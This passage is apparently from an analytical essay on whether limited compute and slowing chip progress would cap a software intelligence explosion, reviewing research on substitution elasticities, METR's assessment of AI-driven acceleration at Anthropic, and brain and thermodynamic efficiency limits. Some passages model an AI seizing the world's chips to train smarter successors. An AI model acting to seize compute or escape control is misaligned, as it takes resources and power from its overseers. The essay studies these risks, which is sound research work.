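When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term with *L* shrinks towards zero as thinking grows. Only the compute term is left, and it sets a ceiling. If today's *K* and *L* both count as 1 and the weights are equal, the ceiling is

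2^(σ/(1−σ))

times today's research effort. The table shows how quickly research effort approaches it.

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

The ceiling limits the pace of research. At σ = 0.5, a superintelligence could do at most two years' worth of research effort each year, but its algorithms could keep improving as long as there were improvements to find.

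The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If compute had a weight of one tenth, the ceiling would be 10 at σ = 0.5 and 10,000 at σ = 0.8. The right weight also changes as a company's compute grows relative to its staff. Suppose a company that started with equal weights and σ = 0.5 now has ten times as much compute and the same staff. Unlimited thinking would speed up its research 11-fold instead of twofold, because researchers have become its scarce input. AI companies' compute has grown faster than their staff, so a ceiling calculated from an older ratio of compute to staff may be too low.

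Whitfill and Wu also work out when the loop accelerates without limit:

- If σ is below 1, it does so only if φ is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, it does so if φ + (1 − γ)λ is above 1.
- If σ is above 1, it does so if φ + λ is above 1.

For example, with φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and equal weights, an explosion occurs if σ is above 1 (0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2) but not if σ is 1 (0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8). Whitfill and Wu think it implausible that φ is above 1, because then a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

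Whether σ is just above or just below 1 matters less for the gain from a fixed stock of chips than these conditions suggest. At σ = 0.9, research could not accelerate endlessly, but with equal weights on labor and compute it could still speed up by as much as 512-fold.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their data consist of 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per researcher, so they fitted the line

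ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, meaning that compute per researcher rose by about 2.6% when researchers became 1% more expensive relative to compute. That would make thinking and compute good substitutes, so a fixed supply of compute would put no ceiling on research progress.

Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. It replaces *K* with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, so the best estimate is zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

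The two answers differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As operations got cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on them, which is what we would expect if compute could replace people. But the price of experiments at the scale of the best models rose even faster than the cost of researchers. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on the input whose price was rising faster, which suggests that people couldn't replace it.

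The data are too weak to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the model behind that estimate fits the data so closely. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

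The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It fell to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of compute. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would rule out an explosion unless φ were above 1. Even so, a σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling at about 325 times today's effort with equal weights, whereas with a σ near zero, research would hardly speed up.

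### Small experiments and research taste

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calls the shortage of compute for experiments one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. Davidson replies that better researchers could learn more from small experiments and choose all their experiments better.

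Running experiments at a smaller scale could save a lot of compute. A company whose research compute equals a third of its training compute can't run one full-size test, but it can run 333 tests at a thousandth of full size. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a factor *x*, the number of useful small experiments that fit into the compute of one full-size run. They note that a constant *x* would not change whether there is an intelligence explosion. To keep loosening the constraint, AIs would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

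Better algorithms do not necessarily relieve a shortage of compute for experiments. They reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so a company can run more tests on models of that ability with the same chips. But they also make the best models correspondingly more capable, and if the models used in tests have to keep up with the best ones, the company can still run only the same number of tests.

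Sceptics answer that some algorithms, like the transformer, show their value only at large scale, so researchers who relied on small tests might reject them. For the same reason, past efficiency gains came partly from larger training runs, so they may overstate what an AI could achieve on fixed hardware.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that growth in training runs exaggerates measured algorithmic progress only slightly, because AI companies probably measure it every few months, which leaves little time for the runs to grow in between. In an invented example with a full year between measurements, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. When it tests the 2026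 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, so the gain that doesn't depend on extra compute is 2.5-fold.

In the example, the correction lowers the annual growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which matters if the loop is barely strong enough to accelerate. Davidson's reply is also about measurement, and does not settle the sceptics' practical worry that an AI restricted to small tests would fail to find the best large-scale algorithms.

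Choosing experiments better is the more promising half of Davidson's reply. This is research taste, a term that the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI development, also uses. By definition,

progress = number of experiments × research taste

Adding researchers mainly helps to prepare and run experiments, so a shortage of chips limits how much they can speed up research. Better taste makes each experiment the chips can run more valuable. If σ is 0.5, for instance, an unlimited number of researchers at today's level would double the pace of research, while an unlimited number with five times the taste would increase it tenfold. Using a single σ for "thinking" hides this difference because it treats a better researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones.

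Nobody knows how good research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, can get. Suppose that one experiment in twenty currently leads to an improvement. An AI that could tell in advance which one would succeed could progress twenty times as fast with the same ideas. To go faster, it would need ideas that bring larger improvements. It would still need some tests to find errors in its theories, and each test can provide only a limited amount of information.

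### Limits on parallel research

More chips for experiments would not remove every delay. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams that make the same discovery are hardly more useful than one. Extra researchers, human or AI, speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

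One obstacle is serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Training steps must also happen in sequence, so even at one second each, DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 steps would take 2.7 days, however many AIs were working on the research. More compute allows more runs in parallel, but Trammell says that shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

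Having to run experiments one after another is much less of a problem when the experiments are small. A model in the NanoGPT contest trains in about 77 seconds, so an AI could run about 1,100 such tests in a row in a day, each based on the results of the last. If a leading model takes three months to train, an AI can learn from only four in a row each year. This gives an AI another reason to rely on small tests, which makes it a bigger problem if their results are misleading.

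The other obstacle is coordinating many copies. Trammell expects AIs to be much easier to coordinate than people. But this would be a large one-time improvement, and rapid growth in the number of researchers could offset it.

Trammell calls whatever helps researchers work side by side "parallelization technology". Examples include software that manages teams of AI agents, and simulators that let many people test changes at once. The amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to employ them together. That gives three cases:

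- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the amount of research effort grows. The feedback loop then works as the usual models predict.
- It improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technology that the researchers are working on. There is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may then raise the growth rate once, without making it rise indefinitely.

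Trammell doesn't say which case is most likely, because hardly anyone has studied the question. One proposed experiment would give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measure how much each team achieves in a fixed time.

The argument applies best to a growing number of similar researchers. Trammell notes that AIs could get around the shortage of compute by becoming more intelligent or by thinking in more varied ways. Copies of today's AIs share the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A superintelligence would rely less on having many researchers, but even one perfect researcher would have to wait for a training run to end.

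### Efficiency and capability

Growth models usually treat having better AI researchers as the same thing as having more of them. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper instead distinguishes between efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research the AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold back the research. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

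For each, Tadepalli calculates a return, which has to be above 1. The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 in natural logarithms, so the return is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Each doubling of all the research done so far therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just enough to support the next doubling of research.

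Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the growth that came from larger training runs, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45.

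Both returns are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, which is a more reliable result. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

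A superintelligence could do nearly all research tasks, so its prospects would depend mainly on efficiency. At a return of 1.07, its progress would start slowly, and once efficiency is the limiting factor, each doubling of total research would raise the growth rate by only about 5%. Other estimates of the return that Tadepalli collects range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

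Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so we can't tell from these numbers whether experiments would run short. Adding experiments would probably lower the return to efficiency. Suppose compute for experiments tripled every year while staff grew 2.4-fold, the two had equal weights, and σ was 1. Total research inputs then grew by an average of 0.98 a year in logarithms, and the return on them was 0.92/0.98 = 0.94. With compute fixed, only thinking would grow, halving the return to 0.47, far too low for an explosion. The return could be much higher if σ were well above 1 or if taste improved quickly.

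### What sped up at Anthropic

Past trends can't easily show whether thinking or compute drives progress, because both have grown steadily together. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) conclude from this steady growth that time horizons must grow in proportion to compute. If that were true, a fixed stock of chips would stop progress. But they assume a link between compute and algorithms that already rules out a software-only explosion, so their result isn't evidence against one.

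A sudden change of pace is more informative, and METR reported one in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

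Other ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

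According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why AI progress sped up. This is the finding most relevant to a fixed stock of chips.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she calculates how much extra thinking this might have taken. Since algorithms are only one source of progress, doubling the overall pace might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers and experiment compute matter equally and σ is 1, research effort grows with the square root of thinking, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much thinking. Cotra guesses about ten times as much, because ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report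 a speed-up of about twelve times from its internal models.

The answer depends heavily on σ. With equal weights and no extra compute for experiments, tripling research effort takes 9 times as much thinking at σ = 1, about 14 times at 0.8 and about 26 times at 0.7. Below about 0.61, no amount of thinking would be enough. So if better thinking did make algorithms improve three times as fast, compute is a much weaker constraint than the lower estimates of σ imply.

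Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the more limited conclusion that the report counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling does not test that view. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks.

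A speed-up could also come from more compute for experiments rather than better thinking. A company's compute for experiments can grow at a different rate from the compute it uses to train its models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

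Tadepalli's argument uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays on its old path, but only twice as much if compute for experiments doubles too. The doubled pace alone doesn't show which of these happened, and an AI with a fixed stock of chips could repeat only the first.

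The acceleration may also have a different cause. The writer nostalgebraist, in a comment added in late 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributes that change to AI agents doing research, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models sped up in a similar way, also once, in late 2025. That change might therefore be the same one-time gain from training models to reason, reached a year later.

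This fits the lower figure of 1.4 that METR gets when it includes all developers, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI is causing most of the acceleration now, but the reasons for that judgement are redacted.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and explained that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason. A break in OpenAI's loss curve therefore can't be the effect that nostalgebraist describes.

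Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same private sample of the company's code. They find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the losses: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of that range, would take about three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one.

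Steady growth in compute would not normally produce such a break. Even when compute grows by the same factor every year, loss usually falls more and more slowly as it approaches the lowest value any model could reach. OpenAI must have started to increase its training compute faster, found better methods or data, or begun using a backlog of better methods or data.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a backlog. According to this LessWrong commenter, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then train several larger models in quick succession, with compute that it already had. On this account the break reflects ordinary human research, held up and then released, together with larger training runs.

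The earlier part of the record gives the backlog explanation some support. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out about a year apart. At the slow rate, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. AI did not do the research for GPT-4, so large drops can happen without AI's help. But if the backlog explanation is right, the rapid fall will also end once OpenAI has used up its delayed improvements and spare compute, and the record since February is too short to test that.

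The loss record separates the effects of thinking and compute less well than METR's work at Anthropic does, because loss falls both when a company trains more efficiently and when it trains with more compute. Davidson's test with scaled-down models would help. OpenAI could train two models with equal compute, one using its methods from before the break and one using its latest, and see how much of the improvement remained. OpenAI would also have to publish how much compute its researchers used to find the latest methods to show whether an AI could have found them on a fixed stock of chips.

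## Would hardware limits bind early?

Hardware limits would bind early if an AI used up what existing chips could give it before it was capable enough to get better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this. They explain why in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page in their book's online supplement. There they mainly criticise the argument that developers should build powerful AI soon, while it would still need most of the world's chips, so that no reserve of hardware could build up. They reply that such an AI might be clever enough to find algorithms and chip designs that soon lead to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs.

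Those who doubt that hardware limits would bind early give three reasons: people think using very little energy, some abilities may appear only once a system passes a threshold, and the chips that train an AI can later run it. Forecasters often add a fourth reason, that software changes faster than factories do.

### The brain's energy use

A data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person uses only as much power as a large light bulb. The whole body uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. They conclude that AI could become much more efficient.

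The comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because a data centre does far more thinking than one person. By the earlier estimates, 100,000 H100s could run between 150,000 and 2 million copies of a large model at about the pace of human thought. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the data centre roughly doubles that, so each copy would use 70 to 930 watts, or 3.5 to 47 times as much as a brain. The true gap is larger, since present models can't do everything a person can, but nobody knows how much larger.

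The gap is much wider for learning. A brain running on 20 watts for 30 years uses about 5 megawatt-hours. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation uses about 100 gigawatt-hours, nearly 20,000 times as much. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also puts the brain's advantage in learning at orders of magnitude. But all copies of a model share the result of one training run. Divided among a million copies, the energy comes to about 100 kilowatt-hours each, a fiftieth of what the brain used.

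A brain might use less energy than a chip because its hardware needs less energy for each operation, or because its algorithm needs fewer operations. An AI with a fixed stock of chips could copy only the algorithm. Carlsmith's central estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. An H100 matches that but uses 35 times as much power. If the estimate is right, the brain's energy advantage in thinking comes from its hardware.

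The brain's learning algorithm looks more promising. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years, a hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. It also learns from much less data. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and graphics chips, estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that a person thinks through about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime, and that GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as many. An AI that discovered how brains do this might be able to train its successors on the same chips with a hundredth of the compute. This is the best version of the argument from the brain, but the saving could range from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, because Cannell puts a brain's lifetime computation between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.

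Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, based on the gap between processors and neurons mentioned earlier. They calculate that a digital mind running on hardware that existed in 2025 could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if it took a thousand transistor switches in a row to do the work of one neural signal.

The example assumes circuits wired specially for the job. The chips in data centres have to fetch a model's parameters from memory, which is one reason existing Nvidia systems can run a large model at only about 70 times the pace of human thought. The example therefore shows what today's transistors could do in new chips, which somebody would have to manufacture.

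### Thresholds

The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but too fast for other animals to adapt. Industrialisation was faster still. If AI has similar thresholds, a modest gain from existing chips could have very large effects.

In Cannell's account of human evolution, language emerged after the computation available for learning grew about tenfold. Human brains are about three times larger than expected for a primate, a longer childhood contributed another factor of three, and smaller adjustments made up the rest. A system that started with OpenAI's chips could get at most about ten times more computing power by gathering all the others, which the account suggests might be enough for a similar advance. But Cannell thinks language was a one-time transition, because it already lets minds share any idea they can express. Today's AIs have language, so they can't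 gain from crossing that threshold again.

It is also hard to say where the next threshold might be. An AI might cross it on existing chips if that takes ten times more effective compute, but might stall before reaching it if that takes a million times more. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that AI systems sometimes gain abilities abruptly, but he thinks nobody has yet turned this into a good argument that AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people.

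Thorstad also argues that extra computing power improves performance less and less. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of underground oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly.

However, whether a linear gain is small depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points of advantage multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. A program 400 points ahead scores about 91% on average, and one 800 points ahead scores 99%. Thorstad is right about the ratings, but a steady rise in rating still turns an even match into one the opponent almost always loses. This argument is weaker for weather prediction, where much more computing power may extend the useful forecast only slightly.

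### From training to running copies

If training an AI takes more computing power than running it, the chips used for training become available as soon as training ends. By the calculation in an earlier section, they can often run hundreds of thousands of copies.

AI companies do not leave those chips idle, though. They start training the next model, run experiments or serve customers. During reinforcement learning, many chips are also already running copies of the model being trained. The AI would gain chips only if the company gave up some other use for them. Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so using all of that compute to run copies instead would only have doubled the number of copies. The argument explains well why the first superintelligence might exist in many copies from the start, but it gives little reason to expect a large gain after that.

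More copies are also no smarter than the first one. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell assumes that an AI would have to train a new model to become much more intelligent, and that each new level would take about ten times as much compute as the last. Cannell guessed that human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP to train. In April 2023 the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips by Cannell's count, and together they could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. If human level took 10^26 FLOP, the next level would take about 10^27, and an AI that seized every one of those chips could not have finished training it in a week.

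Hardware growth has greatly loosened this limit. The chips sold by mid-2026 could perform 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP a day at their rated speed. Starting from 10^26, gaining two levels would take 10^27 + 10^28 FLOP, or about four days, and a third would take another 37. At a more realistic 40% of rated speed, the first two would take ten days and the third another three months. But the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP already, so an AI would start higher up, where each level takes longer. It would also need every chip in the world for a single training run.

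### Software before factories

The constraints can naturally be ordered by the speed of Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's three feedback loops, described at the start. Software is the fastest, followed by chip design and then new factories. If software alone can make an AI much more capable, the AI will have that extra capability when it starts on the slower stages.

Cannell doubts that software has so much room left. He notes that video game programmers learned to get nearly everything out of each new generation of hardware within a few years, and that no engineer could now make a modern game engine run on an Atari 2600. He also points out that evolution arrived at similar brain circuits in several distant lineages, and that AI researchers then found much the same solution in neural networks, whose learning approximately follows the rules of probability theory. He concludes that a radically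 better design must be rare and hard to find, and that each year of smooth progress makes its existence less likely.

Chess is a good counterexample to the argument from video games. Hippke's estimate showed that programmers were still finding large improvements to chess programs for a 1994 desktop computer more than twenty years later. Progress since Cannell's post is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI software was near its limit. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since April 2023, they are now about fifty times as efficient. Cannell's main claim, that a *sudden* gain of many orders of magnitude is unlikely, could still be true. In the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell agreed that the argument about software is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

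Thorstad gives a more general reason to expect software progress to slow. People find the easiest ideas first, so the remaining ones tend to be harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the research effort behind it grew 18-fold.

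But chips are an encouraging example for people who expect an intelligence explosion. The 18-fold increase in research effort was spread over about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each doubling required only about 14% more effort than the one before. When an AI's software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many copies, which provides 100% more effort. If software ideas got harder to find only as quickly as chip ideas did, progress would accelerate.

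Software ideas seem to get harder to find much faster than ideas in Thorstad's own example, which makes the case for diminishing returns stronger for software. Tadepalli's estimate of the return to efficiency, 1.07, implies that each doubling of efficiency takes about 91% more effort than the last. At 100%, self-improvement would stop accelerating, so there is almost no margin even before limited compute for experiments slows progress.

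Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A tenfold or hundredfold gain from existing chips might be no more than that. If so, someone could accept his argument and still expect an AI to gain enough from existing hardware to become dangerous or extremely useful.

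### Landauer's limit

After software, the next stage is better chip design, and physics limits how far that can go. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) explains the best-known limit, Landauer's principle. Whenever a computer erases a bit, for example by overwriting it, it must release at least this much energy as heat:

*kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, or about 0.018 electronvolts (eV).

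An H100 that draws 700 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s uses 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. If a 16-bit operation has to erase both of its inputs, or 32 bits, it needs at least 9 × 10^−20 joules. The H100 uses nearly 8 million times as much.

Cannell thinks the achievable improvement is far smaller. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that a conventional computer needs about 1 eV per bit to avoid frequent errors, and that its wires also lose energy along their whole length. A 2021 graphics chip used a few hundred electrons, at about 1 eV each, to switch a transistor. That is about a hundred times the minimum of one electron, or perhaps only ten times if the minimum must also cover about ten short pieces of wire per transistor. In practice, Cannell expected less than a tenfold further gain in energy efficiency.

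The figure of 8 million compares the chip's energy use with the least energy that any machine would need to get the same answer. Cannell's figure of 10 to 100 instead compares it with what the same circuits would use if engineers built them from the smallest possible parts, without changing the operations inside each multiplication.

### Are brains near the limit?

Cannell applies the same reasoning to the brain. He calculates that its synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt and its wiring about the same, and he estimates that the whole brain uses about 10 watts. That would put the brain within a factor of about ten of the limit for a computer of its size. Yudkowsky had estimated that it was half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. If Cannell is right, chips that match the brain's efficiency will have little room left to improve, so an AI could not add a large,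 rapid improvement in ordinary hardware to its software gains.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, replies that Cannell has mistaken engineering limits for laws of physics. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that makes a bit reliable, and only Landauer's minimum has to turn into heat. Cannell's estimate for multiplying two 8-bit numbers is about 6,000 eV because it assumes that the circuit represents each number by a quantity of charge, as synapses do. A digital circuit could in principle do it for less than 0.32 eV. Moving information also has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

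Cannell replied that the limit was meant only for conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they erase, and agreed to state this more carefully. With that qualification, the two positions are mostly compatible. Other evidence also depends on which limit is meant. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, may be close to their physical limit in size. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert expects them to be very far from the limit in energy, because a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit.

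A better reply from critics is that a superintelligence would not need to be more efficient than a brain. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* suggests that it could "make a brain the size of a factory". A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Even if its chips were a hundred times less efficient than brains, it could do the thinking of half a million people, with its parts connected far more closely than people can be. So poor energy efficiency makes thinking more expensive, but does much less to limit how intelligent a system can become. An AI using existing chips would be limited more by how many chips there are.

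### The slowing of chip progress

Tim Dettmers, who researches efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that people who expect much more powerful AI neglect "the physical reality of computation". Dettmers makes this argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025. According to Turck's summary in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the main obstacle is moving data in and out of memory.

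Most computers keep their memory separate from their processors, so every number has to travel between them. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. An H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second but read only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes from memory in that time, so it has to do about 300 operations with each byte to run at full speed. Cannell calculates that reading the connections of a brain-sized network from memory 3 cm away, a hundred times a second, would take 300 kilowatts. A brain avoids this transfer because its synapses both store the connections and use them. Smaller transistors don't help much, because making them half as wide fits four times as many on a chip but leaves room for only twice as many wires to the memory outside.

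Other evidence also suggests that chip progress is slowing:

- The number of transistors a dollar buys stagnated more than a decade ago, according to Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*.
- Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that graphics chips will stop improving between about 2027 and 2035, when transistors can't get any smaller. It puts the final speed at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. An H100 already reaches about 7 × 10^13, which leaves a gain of 1.5 to 15 times per chip.
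- Part of the recent progress came from using narrower numbers, which designers can't repeat for long. According to NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, its 4-bit format makes training 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit and running models up to 3 times as fast, usually with little loss of accuracy. After 4 bits, only two more halvings are possible.

More spending can make up for slower improvement in chips, but only for a while. *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, projects that the largest training systems will become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028. If budgets then stop growing and chips improve only 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase will take 22 years.

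Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI replied to Dettmers a week after the essay appeared. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presents Fu's argument that developers leave most of their chips' computing power unused. Training runs use about 20% of it, and running models often uses less than 10%. Fu expects that designing software and hardware together could bring the next tenfold gain. Together AI sells this kind of optimisation, so it has an interest in the claim, but low utilisation is well documented. Perfect engineering could speed up a job that uses 20% of a chip's computing power by at most a factor of five.

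For a fixed stock of chips, Fu's argument matters more than Dettmers's. Slow improvement in future chips doesn't make the present ones less capable, and it means an AI loses less by not waiting for better ones. Dettmers's point about data movement does apply to existing chips, though, because data movement limits the size of an efficient training run, as described earlier. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that three-month runs become impossible only above about 10^31 FLOP. That is about a hundred times what all the chips sold by mid-2026 could perform in three months at 40% utilisation. Data movement would therefore make a single run on all those chips inefficient rather than impossible, and an AI could still use them for several smaller runs.

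### What exotic hardware could add

Exotic hardware could close the gap between Cannell's factor of 10 to 100 and the thermodynamic factor of 8 million, but nobody can yet mass-produce a general-purpose computer that would close much of it.

| Kind | What it could add | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible computers | Energy use below Landauer's limit, by not erasing bits | Rudimentary devices in 2020 |
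| Superconducting circuits | Wires that lose almost no energy | Materials exist, but need strong cooling |
| Optical connections | Cheap data transfer over long distances | In use between machines, too bulky for the finest wiring on a chip |
| Analog chips | Storage and arithmetic in the same place, as in a brain | Prototypes, most efficient at low precision |
| Quantum computers | Very large gains on a few kinds of problem | Small machines, very sensitive to noise |
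| Grown brain tissue | The brain's energy efficiency | Small circuits in laboratories |
| Molecular machinery | Very small, dense computers | Speculative |

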